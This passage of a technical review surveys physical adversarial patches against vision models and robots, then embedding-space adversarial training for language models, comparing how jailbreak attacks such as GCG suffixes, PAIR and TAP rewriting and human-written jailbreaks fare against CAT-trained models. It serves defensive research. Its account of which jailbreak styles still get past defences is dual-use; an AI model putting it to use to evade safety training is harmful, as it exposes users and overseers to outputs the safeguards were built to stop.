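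Under the strongest attack, smoothing raised accuracy by 37.5 points, and one L-infinity-trained network gained 17.5. That smaller gain amounts to only seven signs, and most of the other L-infinity-trained networks were at best marginally more accurate than the undefended one. Smoothing gave inconsistent results, so Wu and colleagues averaged five runs.

The smoothing result may also overstate how well smoothing resists stickers. Unlike Ghiasi and colleagues' Shadow Attack, the attack objective that Wu and colleagues give does not average the loss over noisy copies of the image. An attack that did might find stickers that fool a smoothed classifier more often.

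### Failed training or the wrong threat model?

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for these weak results. Norm-bounded training might have been too difficult to make the networks robust at all, or it might have made them robust to the wrong attacks. To find out which, they attacked the same kinds of defended network with the perturbations each defence was designed to resist.

| Task | Defence | Attack | Undefended | Defended |
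|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Curriculum L-infinity, up to 16/255 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.0 | 73.6 |
| Faces | Smoothing, σ = 1 | L2, 3.0 | 3.2 | 83.0 |
| Traffic signs | Curriculum L-infinity, up to 16/255 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 24.7 | 86.8 |
| Traffic signs | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | L2, 1.0 | 25.8 | 55.7 |

Smoothing did protect against L2 attacks, and with σ = 1 it kept 83% accuracy on faces at a budget of 3. But no smoothed network reached 20% accuracy against the eyeglass frames. Wu and colleagues conclude that the norm-bounded threat model is a poor match for physical attacks.

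Unlike the L2 attack, though, the frames concentrate the change in one region, and that change can be about ten times as large in L2 norm. We can't tell from these tests alone which difference matters more, or whether any training could make a network resist such a large local change.

### Training on rectangles

Wu and colleagues showed that a network can learn to resist physical attacks. They kept min-max adversarial training but replaced the norm ball with rectangles of adversarial noise. For each training image, the inner loop slides a grey rectangle across the image and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then runs PGD on the pixels inside that rectangle, with an L-infinity budget of half the full pixel range.

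The rectangle covers about 10% of a face photograph or 5% of a traffic-sign image. Trying every position is slow, so a faster version uses the gradient to pick 30 candidate positions for faces or 10 for signs.

Rectangle training with the full search is 90.5% accurate on stop signs against 1,000 steps of the sticker attack, and 84% accurate with the faster search. It is also far more robust to eyeglass frames than either norm-based defence. On the full set of traffic signs, accuracy without an attack falls from 98.7% to 92.5% with the full search and to 95.8% with the faster one.

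The defence also works against shapes it never trained on, including triangles and a heart. Robustness transfers here, but only between attacks that cover part of the image.

Wu and colleagues then tested a patch attack on both tasks. They used a few training images to compute a patch meant to make the model predict one wrong label, and they placed it at random. The table shows accuracy for three patch sizes, each given as a percentage of the image.

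| Defence | Faces, 5% | Faces, 10% | Faces, 20% | Signs, 5% | Signs, 10% | Signs, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 41.2 | 9.8 | 75.9 | 58.6 | 33.1 |
| Curriculum L-infinity, up to 16/255 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 23.5 | 86.9 | 70.2 | 51.1 |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 81.1 | 58.8 | 26.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 | 48.8 |
| Rectangles | 98.7 | 97.8 | 81.2 | 90.7 | 88.4 | 72.3 |

Rectangle training does best in every column, but its protection is limited. When the patch covers 25% of a face photograph, the accuracy of the network in the table drops to 24.2%. The stop-sign results also depend heavily on the training settings. With the full search, final accuracy ranges from 71% to 90.5% across different rectangle shapes and numbers of PGD steps.

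*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) adds that the patch test used universal patches, which are designed to work on many images. Patches tailored to a single image are stronger, so the bottom row may overstate the protection.

Robustness to rectangles does not transfer back to norm-bounded attacks on faces. Under an L-infinity attack of 4/255, the face networks trained against rectangles have between 0.4% and 3.4% accuracy, compared with 1.7% for the undefended network. Rectangle training helps somewhat on traffic signs, where accuracy at 8/255 rises from 24.7% to between 39% and 47%.

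Training on patches doesn't have to reduce accuracy on clean images. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021) reports that its patch-based method beat ordinary training by 4 points on clean images from Tiny ImageNet.

### Why faces and traffic signs gave different results

The defences perform differently against patches on signs and on faces, which suggests that the tasks themselves differ. On signs, both norm-based defences help at every patch size. On faces, L-infinity training lowers accuracy against a 5% patch from 80.7% to 48.3% and helps only against large patches. Smoothing makes no difference at 5% but adds about 17 points at both larger sizes.

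Image size is probably part of the explanation. Stickers that cover 5% of a 32 by 32 image and change each colour value they cover by 0.3 have an L2 norm of about 3.7. The same change per colour value on the eyeglass frames has a norm about eight times as large, because the photograph has 49 times as many pixels.

But L2 length alone is not enough to predict the damage. With σ = 0.25 smoothing, accuracy is 14.8% on traffic signs under an L2 attack of size 3.0 that can change any pixel, and 62.5% on the stop signs under stickers of probably similar L2 length. The test images differ, but the most likely reason for the gap is that the stickers confine the attacker to a few small rectangles.

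The position of the change probably matters too. Eyeglass frames always cover the area around the eyes, which is important for recognising a face, while the patches are placed at random. The frame attack also succeeds if it causes any error. These differences may explain why smoothing does better against a 10% patch than against frames that cover only 6.5%. Wu and colleagues didn't vary image size, position and the attacker's goal separately, so these explanations remain untested.

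### Patches made for other networks

ImageNet-Patch reduces the computation needed for patch tests by reusing patches optimised in advance. Pintor and colleagues optimised ten patches against three ordinary networks, with each patch aimed at a different label. Each patch measures 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. They pasted each one into 5,000 ImageNet photographs with random rotations and shifts.

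Averaging the published results within each group of three networks gives these percentages:

| Networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Output is the patch's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to design the patches | 61.3 | 16.5 | 43.2 |
| Other ordinary networks | 71.0 | 47.4 | 7.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 60.0 | 45.5 | 0.4 |
| Trained on much more data | 79.5 | 66.9 | 4.7 |

The patch lowers accuracy by 14.5 points for the adversarially trained networks and by 23.6 for the other ordinary networks. Pintor and colleagues call these drops similar, which understates the difference. The adversarially trained networks also almost never predict the label the attacker wanted. But they are less accurate on clean images to begin with, so they end up slightly less accurate under the patch than ordinary networks. An engineer who wants the most correct answers would do better with a network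 trained on more data.

None of these results isolates the effect of L2 training. Pintor and colleagues don't say which norm was used to train their three defended networks, but they took the networks from RobustBench, which has no L2 track for ImageNet, so all three are almost certainly L-infinity models. A wider comparison of 127 networks puts every adversarially trained model in one group, so it can't separate the effects of different norms either.

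The test is also easy for the defended networks because the patches were not designed against them. The patches produce the intended label 43% of the time on the networks they were designed for, but only 7% of the time on other ordinary networks. An attacker who designed a patch against a defended network might succeed much more often. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that ready-made patches give only an approximate measure of robustness.

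### Robust detectors and printed clothes

Zhang and colleagues' clothes study includes such an adaptive attack, using real fabric. They attacked an object detector, which has a backbone (a general image network that extracts features) and further modules that locate and classify objects, in this case people.

The defended detector came from *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023). Li and colleagues started with a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, whereas earlier researchers had started with an ordinary one and used adversarial training only while teaching the network to detect objects.

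They compared the two approaches on a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, using average precision (AP). AP rises when the detector finds more of the objects and falls when it raises false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

| Training | Clean AP | AP under L-infinity attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 |

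The attack in the last column targets the class labels. A robust backbone improves both scores compared with adversarial training on an ordinary backbone, so robustness learned on classification carries over to detection. But the attack is a small L-infinity perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN that Li and colleagues had trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 against printed shirts and trousers. They filmed two people turning in a circle and counted the attack as successful in each frame where the detector missed the person. The table gives the attack's success rates, so lower is better for the defender.

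| Clothes designed against | Undefended detector | L-infinity-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 96.1 | 5.5 |
| Detector with feature clipping | 78.1 | 7.8 |
| L-infinity-trained detector | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| All three at once | 96.1 | 64.8 |

Clothes designed to fool an ordinary detector almost always do, but they rarely fool the L-infinity-trained one. Norm training can therefore help against large, visible patterns as well as the faint ones that a camera erases, so Wang and colleagues' explanation must be incomplete.

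Most of that protection disappears when the attacker designs clothes for the norm-trained detector. The highest success rate against it is then 76.6%, compared with 96.1% for the undefended one. Norm training lowers the success rate by about 91 points when the clothes were designed for a different detector, but by only about 20 when each detector is tested on the outfit that works best against it. ImageNet-Patch is closer to the first case.

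An L2 limit on features inside the network is no more dependable against these attacks than one on the pixels. Feature clipping, used in the second row, sets such a limit because patches tend to produce features with unusually large norms. It offers almost no protection against the clothes. Those designed for the undefended detector fool the clipped one 95.3% of the time, and those designed for the clipped detector fool it 99.2% of the time. In a separate digital test, making an adversarial patch 1.5 times as wide was enough to remove the benefit of clipping.

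The experiment was small. All the success rates correspond to whole numbers out of 128 frames, and those frames show only two people. The physical results include no comparison with ordinary clothes, so they don't show how often the detectors would have missed the same people anyway. Averaging over all angles also hides that the outfit designed against all three detectors succeeded more than 80% of the time when the wearer faced the camera, whatever the defence.

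Digital results did not reliably predict which defence would do best against real fabric. In simulation, Jedi, a defence that finds and paints over suspicious regions, had an average precision (AP) of 17.2 against the outfit designed to attack all three detectors, compared with 11.1 for L-infinity training. When the outfit was printed, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against Jedi and 64.8% against the L-infinity-trained detector. Zhang and colleagues attribute Jedi's good digital result to unrealistic rendering.

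### Printed patches on the ground and in front of robots

Some printed attacks fail even without a special defence. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested printed patches in a desert against detectors built for aerial and satellite images, and found them "entirely ineffective". It concludes that the real-world threat from adversarial examples may be overstated.

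Recent experiments with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, make that conclusion hard to generalise. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch 18 cm square in a robot arm's workspace cut the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. In simulation, compressing or blurring the camera images did not suppress the attack.

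*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that patches also worked on a physical robot when the attacker had no access to the model's internals, though it describes only a few trials. The paper notes that a real robot's smoothed movements can partly compensate for wrong decisions, an advantage image classifiers don't have.

The defences in these experiments mostly target patches directly. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a defence that detects attacks by checking where the robot appears in the camera image. A robot arm completed 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence.

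*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) comes closer to norm-based training. It fine-tunes the image encoder to produce similar features for clean and attacked images, much as Dai and colleagues' regulariser does, and this reduces task failures in simulation. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares its own encoder training with this method, in tests that include printed patches of 5 to 20 cm and a real robot arm.

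No published robot experiment appears to compare an L2-trained model with an ordinary one. A fair comparison would need a new patch designed for each model. Reusing the ordinary model's patch could make L2 training look far more protective than it is, as happened with the L-infinity-trained detector.

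## How does training against L2 changes to embeddings protect a language model?

Embedding-space training makes most of the language models tested so far much harder to jailbreak with suffix attacks, which append a computed string of tokens to a harmful request. The L2 balls used in training contain practically none of those attacks, so a guarantee over those balls can't explain the protection. The first theorem on the subject also explains little of it. The experiments cover models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, which became less useful after training, by amounts ranging from slight to severe.

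### From text to L2 balls

A language model looks up each token of a prompt in its embedding matrix, a table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Llama 2, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and its 7-billion-parameter version gives each one a vector of 4,096 numbers. If E(v) is the vector for token v, the rest of the network receives a prompt of n tokens v₁, …, vₙ as the list E(v₁), …, E(vₙ).

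An embedding-space attacker adds a vector δᵢ to each entry of that list. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) limits each vector separately, so that ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i. The maximum size of the whole change therefore grows with the number of tokens in the prompt. If all n vectors reach the limit, the L2 length of the whole change is ε√n, which is 5ε for a request of 25 tokens.

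They set ε relative to the average length of the model's embeddings, so a budget of 0.05 lets each vector move by up to 5% of that length.

### The CAT objective

Each training example for continuous adversarial training (CAT) has three parts: a harmful request x, a safe reply y and a harmful reply ŷ. The safe reply is always the same short refusal. A second dataset supplies ordinary requests with good answers. CAT then solves

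minimise over θ: the average over (x, y, ŷ) of [ −log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) ] + the average over ordinary (x, y) of [ −log f(y | x) ]

where f(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to reply y after prompt x. The three terms have different jobs:

- The *toward* term, −log f(y | x + δ), falls as the refusal becomes more likely.
- The *away* term, log f(ŷ | x + δ), falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely.
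- The *utility* term, −log f(y | x), falls as the model gives better answers to ordinary requests. It involves no perturbation.

An inner loop computes the perturbation δ, as in adversarial training on images, but it targets one particular harmful reply, ŷ, instead of any error. The loop takes ten gradient steps to make ŷ as likely as possible while staying inside the L2 balls.

Without a limit, the away term would dominate training, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. In preliminary runs, models in which this term fell very far stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set thresholds of 0.5 for the toward term and −5 for the away term, which correspond to probabilities of about 61% for the refusal and 0.7% for the harmful reply. They reduce a term's gradient to almost zero once the term passes its threshold. They also train on seven ordinary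 examples for each harmful one.

The objective closely follows that of R2D2 (Mazeika et al., 2024). R2D2's inner loop searches for actual token suffixes, which takes far more computation than perturbing embeddings.

### CAPO, the variant without ordinary data

Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) replaces the three terms with a comparison to the original model, f₀. Define

h = log [ f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x) ] − log [ f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x) ]

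This measures how much more likely the refusal has become, relative to the harmful reply, since training began. The model being trained receives the perturbed request, while the original model receives the clean one. Perturbing the original model's input too made training unstable in a related set-up.

CAPO minimises the average of (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the odds of refusal over the harmful reply should rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Overshooting the target raises the loss as much as falling short by the same amount, so training does not keep pushing the harmful reply's probability down. CAPO therefore needs no dataset of ordinary requests to stop the model from refusing everything.

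### What the first experiments found

Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned five open models and attacked them with 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Their main suffix attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens for the suffix. The table gives the percentage of requests on which GCG succeeded and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality.

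| Model | GCG, before | GCG, CAT | GCG, CAPO | MT-Bench, before | MT-Bench, CAT | MT-Bench, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 25 | 5 | 0 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 70 | 5 | 17.5 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 | 17.5 | not run | 6.7 | 5.8 | not run |
| Zephyr-7B | 75 | 5 | not run | 7.3 | 5.5 | not run |
| Llama2-7B | 42.5 | 5 | not run | 6.3 | 6.0 | not run |

The paper's main text gives L2 budgets of 0.05 for Mistral and Llama2, 0.075 for Zephyr, and 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3. Its appendix lists 0.3 for the CAT versions of Gemma and Phi-3, so their true budget is uncertain.

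GCG succeeds much less often after training in every case, but the samples are small. A 5% success rate here means two successes in 40 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%. On some models, training has less effect on attacks that rewrite the request. One such attack still succeeded on 77.5% of requests to Mistral-7B after CAT.

The perturbations, rather than fine-tuning on refusals alone, seem to cause the gain, at least for CAPO against GCG. CAPO lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma-2B by 52.5 points, but the same procedure without perturbations lowered it by only 2.5 points, or one request. On Phi-3-Mini, training without perturbations raised the rate by 2.5 points. A single attack step per training example worked about as well as ten, lowering GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points.

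Spoiled gradients are also an unlikely explanation. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on δ, the embedding-space attack drove its loss to zero on every model, which it could hardly have done with spoiled gradients. The result also shows that the training does not protect a model from someone who has its weights and can change embeddings without limit.

The method takes little compute for adversarial training. R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model to update one suffix, while ten steps in embedding space need 20. Over a whole training run, R2D2 uses 165.6 million passes and CAPO uses 553,000, the 299-fold difference the paper reports. CAT uses 234,000 passes, so R2D2 uses about 708 times as many.

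### Do the gains hold up in other tests?

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, attacked publicly released CAT models, along with CAT and CAPO models that they trained themselves from public code. They also used 40 HarmBench requests. These are their success rates for GCG:

| Model | Undefended | CAT, released | CAT, retrained | CAPO, retrained |
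|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 77.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 | not tested | 32.5 | 55 |
| Llama2-7B | 32.5 | 30 | 32.5 | 0 |
| Llama3-8B | 10 | 2.5 | 22.5 | not tested |

CAT still substantially protects Zephyr and Mistral, though less than in the original experiments. It gives Llama2 almost no protection, and the retrained Llama3 model does worse than the undefended one.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) reports an intermediate result for Llama2. CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 41.0% to 23.6%, compared with a fall from 42.5% to 5% in the original experiments. The three groups used different requests and may have run GCG with different settings. Zhang and colleagues wanted a baseline for their own improved method, so they had no reason to tune CAT carefully, but that can't explain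 the weak result for the released Llama2 model.

### A correlation that probably rests on four models

Xhonneux and colleagues also asked whether robustness in embedding space predicts robustness to suffixes. For a set of Gemma models trained with CAPO, they compared the losses reached by an embedding-space attack and by GCG. A higher loss means the attacker did worse. The correlation was 0.99 (p = 0.0075), and they conclude that continuous attacks can reliably stand in for discrete ones.

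Judging by its p-value, the correlation probably covers four models. For four points drawn from unrelated, normally distributed quantities, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 1 − |r|. A correlation of 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99, gives a p-value of 0.0075. For correlations that round to 0.99, three models would give a p-value of at least 0.06, and five would give 0.002 or less.

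With four models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.68 to nearly 1. The models also share one architecture and one training method. If some had received weak training and others strong, both losses would rise together even if embedding-space robustness predicted suffix robustness poorly among well-defended models. The invented classifiers in the first section showed the same problem.

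The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of the budget. The main text associates a larger ε with more robustness and less utility. But in the appendix, GCG's loss falls from 14.9 to almost zero as ε rises from 0.0125 to 0.1, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rises from 0 to 0.39. That would mean stronger attacks in training made the model less robust and more useful. The appendix may have the direction reversed, since a larger budget is more likely to ruin a model than a smaller one.

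### Why the balls do not contain the attacks

Low loss throughout the balls around a harmful request implies low loss on any jailbreak prompt inside them. This cannot be the general explanation of how the training protects against jailbreaks, for two reasons.

The first is the distance between tokens. *LLaCO* (2026) compared the embeddings of 4,096 randomly chosen tokens with the rest of the vocabulary in each of several pretrained models. The average cosine between two embeddings ranged from 0.016 to 0.030, so a typical pair is almost perpendicular. Two vectors of equal length with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) times that length apart, or about 1.4 times here. This distance is 14 times a budget of 0.1 and 28 times a budget of 0.05.

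A second token can lie within 0.1 lengths of the first only if their cosine exceeds 0.995. In *LLaCO*, at least 99.94% of token pairs have a cosine between −0.2 and 0.2. In a vocabulary of 32,000, each token therefore has on average at most about 19 others outside this range, and most of those could still be far away.

A few tokens have nearly identical embeddings. In Llama, the distances between vocabulary items extend down to zero, according to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025). By contrast, *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) reports that many number tokens in the mathematical model Llemma-7B have no close neighbours. So the balls seldom contain another real prompt, and when they do, it differs only by tokens with nearly identical vectors.

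A suffix also adds tokens, whereas an embedding-space attack moves the vectors that are already there. If a request has 25 tokens and the suffix has 20, the attacked prompt is a list of 45 vectors. Moving the original vectors within L2 balls always gives a list of 25, so no radius ε is large enough to include the attacked prompt.

The protection must therefore come from how the model behaves outside the balls. One possible reason is that GCG and the inner loop of CAT both search for changes that make a particular harmful reply more likely, and differ only in which changes they allow. CAT lowers the probability of that reply at the worst point in the balls, which may leave a wider margin for a suffix to overcome. This would make suffix attacks a favourable test for CAT, because not every jailbreak aims at a fixed reply.

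Dai and colleagues' bound for image models suggests that training against L2 changes to embeddings could protect a language model from another attack if the attacked input has features close to those of some input the training attacker could produce. An adversarial suffix and a small change to the request's embeddings are very different as input vectors, but they might produce similar activations in the network's later layers. Measuring the distance between those activations in a trained model would test this.

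### A theorem for linear transformers

Fu and Wang give the first mathematical account of CAT. They study a much simpler model, a single layer of attention without its usual nonlinear step, on in-context regression. Each prompt contains N worked examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and a query x_q. Each answer is y = w·x, where w is a hidden rule that changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to infer w from the examples and predict the answer to the query.

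An embedding matrix W multiplies each x before it enters the attention layer. During training, the attacker moves each embedded example by an L2 distance of up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead moves the last M examples in the original input space, each by an L2 distance of up to ρ. These altered examples play the role of a jailbreak suffix. The risk R is half the expected squared error under the worst such attack, and the theorem bounds it by

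R ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The numbers σ₁ to σ_d are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches inputs along each of its d main directions. The smallest is σ_min. The notation O(·) hides constant factors. A larger training budget ε lowers the bound because ε appears only in the denominator. Fu and Wang write that this "clearly explains why CAT can defend against jailbreak prompts".

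The simplest version of the problem shows where the robustness comes from. Suppose each x is a single number with variance 1, W is a single number too, and the prompt contains very many examples. The trained model's answer then reduces to s·w·x_q, where

s = W² / (W² + ε²)

With W = 1 and no attack in training, s is 1 and the model gives the right answer. At ε = 1, s falls to 0.5, and at ε = 3, to 0.1. The influence of an attacker who alters the examples shrinks by the same factor. So the model becomes more robust by responding less to the whole prompt, which moves its answers towards zero even when no one is attacking.

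The bound does not show that the trained model is usefully robust, or even that it does better than a model that ignores the prompt. In the proof, the constant at the end equals the average squared value of the correct answer. A model that always answers zero has a risk of only half that.

The proof also treats a term that depends on W as constant. In the one-number version, the lowest achievable value of the training loss that Fu and Wang analyse is 2ε²/(W² + ε²). Training could bring this value arbitrarily close to zero by enlarging W, which makes a ball of fixed radius small by comparison. The factor s would then return to 1 and the protection would disappear. So the theorem is best read as applying to a given embedding matrix.

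Even then, the predicted effect of a small budget is tiny. If the smallest singular value, σ_min, is 1, raising the budget ε from 0 to 0.05 changes the denominator by less than one part in 100,000. The bound changes noticeably only when σ_min is not much larger than ε.

The limit ρ on the test attacker may matter less than it seems. Fu and Wang compare an input x to a token written as a vector of zeros with a single 1. Replacing one token with another moves this vector by √2, so an attacker with ρ = √2 could make any substitution. A suffix of fixed length could then replace M filler tokens. But the theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and an attacker that tries to spoil a numerical prediction, so it is only a loose analogy for whether a real model refuses or complies.

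### Changing the embedding matrix

The bound also depends on how evenly W stretches its inputs. Take two directions and a negligible ε. If both singular values are 1, the fraction in the bound is 2. If one is 2 and the other 0.5, it is 257. Fu and Wang therefore propose ER-CAT, which adds a penalty to the CAT objective:

β · [ (σ₁ − σ̄)² + … + (σ_d − σ̄)² ]

where σ̄ is the mean singular value of the language model's embedding matrix. The penalty pulls the singular values towards one another.

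They tested CAT and ER-CAT on six models with an L2 budget of 0.05 per token, using 100 harmful requests and trying each attack prompt five times. The table shows the average success rate of the four attacks, out of six, that add suffixes. To measure usefulness, they had a language model compare answers to ordinary instructions with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A win rate of 50% means equal quality.

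| Model | Suffix success, original | Suffix success, CAT | Suffix success, ER-CAT | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 64.1 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.0 | 13.2 | 6.9 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6 | 14.9 | 9.7 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
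| Gemma-2B | 23.4 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

CAT lowers the success rate of suffix attacks on every model, but it also cuts Mistral-7B's win rate from 90.96% to 15.76%. The win rate would have been 12.12% with the stricter thresholds that Xhonneux and colleagues had used for the toward and away terms. On Qwen2.5-7B, CAT lowers suffix success from about 55% to 15% while preserving most of the model's usefulness, so protection does not always require a loss as large as Mistral's.

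The losses looked much smaller in the original paper by Xhonneux and colleagues, where Mistral's MT-Bench score fell from 6.7 to 5.8 and its MMLU accuracy from 54.3% to 50.7%. The two groups used different versions of Mistral, but the choice of test probably matters too. MMLU is normally run without the chat template, the markers that format a prompt as a conversation. Xhonneux and colleagues warn that a model can do well on such a test and still refuse ordinary requests in a chat. When they asked Phi-3-Mini 40 harmless questions with the template, it answered 97.5% of them before training, 65% after CAT and 90% after CAPO. Zephyr trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5%.

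Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT achieves a better balance between robustness and usefulness than CAT. Their results support this on four models. Vicuna and Mistral keep more of their usefulness with slightly less protection, while Llama-2 and Qwen gain protection with little loss of usefulness. On Llama-3 and Gemma, however, ER-CAT has a higher average success rate for suffix attacks and a lower win rate than CAT.

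It is also unclear whether the penalty causes the improvements. ER-CAT gives the adversarial part of the objective a weight of 0.1, while plain CAT gives it 0.5. The smaller weight on refusals could alone explain why Vicuna and Mistral stay more useful. Fu and Wang varied the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 on Vicuna and Qwen and found no steady trend in robustness or usefulness. They suggest that the optimiser may cancel much of the change. A run with the smaller weight and no penalty would separate the two effects.

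WARDEN, a method from Zhang and colleagues, leaves the embedding matrix alone and changes how the loss is averaged. Ordinary CAT weights all the perturbed requests in a batch equally, whereas WARDEN weights each one in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where τ is a temperature adjusted during training. At τ = 1, a request whose loss is 2 higher than another's counts about 7.4 times as much, so training concentrates on the requests the model handles worst. On Mistral-7B, WARDEN lowered GCG's success rate from 32.5% to 17.5%. On Llama3-8B, one version lowered it from 22.5% to zero, but the share of harmless questions that the model answered fell from 100% to 65%.

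### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits a model into two parts: f, which turns text into the activations of a hidden layer, and g, which turns those activations into probabilities for the reply. The attacker perturbs the activations between the two, and the training objective becomes

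minimise over θ: the sum over examples of L( g( f(x) + δ ), y )

where L is the loss on the desired reply y. As in CAT, PGD searches for a δ of limited L2 norm that makes a harmful reply more likely. The perturbations apply to the residual stream, the set of running vectors, one per token, that each layer reads and adds to. If f were only the embedding lookup, the method would attack the same vectors as CAT.

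An attack on a deeper layer might imitate jailbreaks that small changes to the embeddings cannot. By the middle of the network, the vectors at the end of a prompt carry information from everything before them, including any suffix, so perturbing those vectors could reproduce part of a suffix's effect without finding the suffix. But many of the states this attack can reach may not correspond to any text, and training the model to handle them could make it less useful without stopping any real jailbreak.

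Zhang and colleagues cite the method's results as evidence that harmful behaviour can survive ordinary safety fine-tuning and that adversarial training is needed to improve robustness meaningfully. Casper and colleagues' earlier version did not target a particular harmful reply. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, fine-tuning with this version in some cases made language models more likely to forget hidden triggers planted by poisoned training data.

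## Which jailbreaks still succeed after embedding-space training?

Jailbreaks that reword a harmful request still succeed against most language models trained on small L2 changes to token embeddings, while attacks that keep the original request and add text around it mostly fail. Two newer methods narrow this gap considerably by perturbing more varied prompts during training, rather than by allowing larger perturbations.

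### How far each attack departs from the training perturbations

CAT shifts each token's vector a short way and leaves the number and order of the tokens alone. Attackers can change much more than that:

- *Optimised suffixes* keep the request and add computed tokens after it.
- *Rewritten requests* express the same aim in different words. In PAIR, a common automated version, a second language model does the rewriting and revises its wording after each refusal.
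- *Translation or a change of tense* keeps the meaning. A translation replaces nearly every token, while a past-tense version may replace only a few.
- *Conversations over several turns* spread the aim over many messages.
- *Embedding changes with no norm limit* have the same form as the training perturbations but can be any length.

In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) retrained Llama3-8B with CAT and attacked it with 40 HarmBench requests. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded. L2 distance can't rank the first four attacks, because it isn't defined between prompts with different numbers of tokens. How much of the original wording survives is a better guide to which attacks succeed.

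| Attack | What happens to the request | Undefended | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unaltered | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | Kept, with a computed suffix | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| AutoDAN | Kept, inside a long generated text | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Kept, inside a long human-written text | 82.5 | 5.0 |
| PAP | Rewritten with a persuasion strategy | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| TAP | Rewritten repeatedly, along several branches | 47.5 | 47.5 |
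| PAIR | Rewritten repeatedly | 67.5 | 70.0 |

CAT lowers attack success to 7.5% or less whenever the prompt still contains the original request, but it makes little or no difference to the two attacks that repeatedly rewrite the request. The same pattern appears in all six models that Dékány and colleagues retrained with CAT (7 to 32 billion parameters), where every rewriting attack succeeds more often than any attack that keeps the request.

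The amount of added text matters much less. AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks add far more text than GCG does, yet CAT stops them at least as well as it stops GCG on this model. CAT probably teaches a model to refuse requests worded like those it was trained on, whatever text surrounds them.

Attacks reused from one model on another support this explanation. Dékány and colleagues took prompts that PAIR had written against a CAT-trained Zephyr-7B and tried them on Llama3-8B. The prompts succeeded on 45.0% of requests against the CAT-trained version of Llama3-8B, but only 22.5% against the undefended version. For TAP, the figures were 47.5% and 22.5%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test used 40 requests and the PAIR gap amounts to nine of them. CAT may give different models a shared weakness that ordinary safety training does not.

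R2D2, which trains on real suffixes, has a similar limit. It reduced GCG's success rate on Zephyr-7B to zero, but PAP still succeeded on 65.0% of requests.

### A worst-case measure

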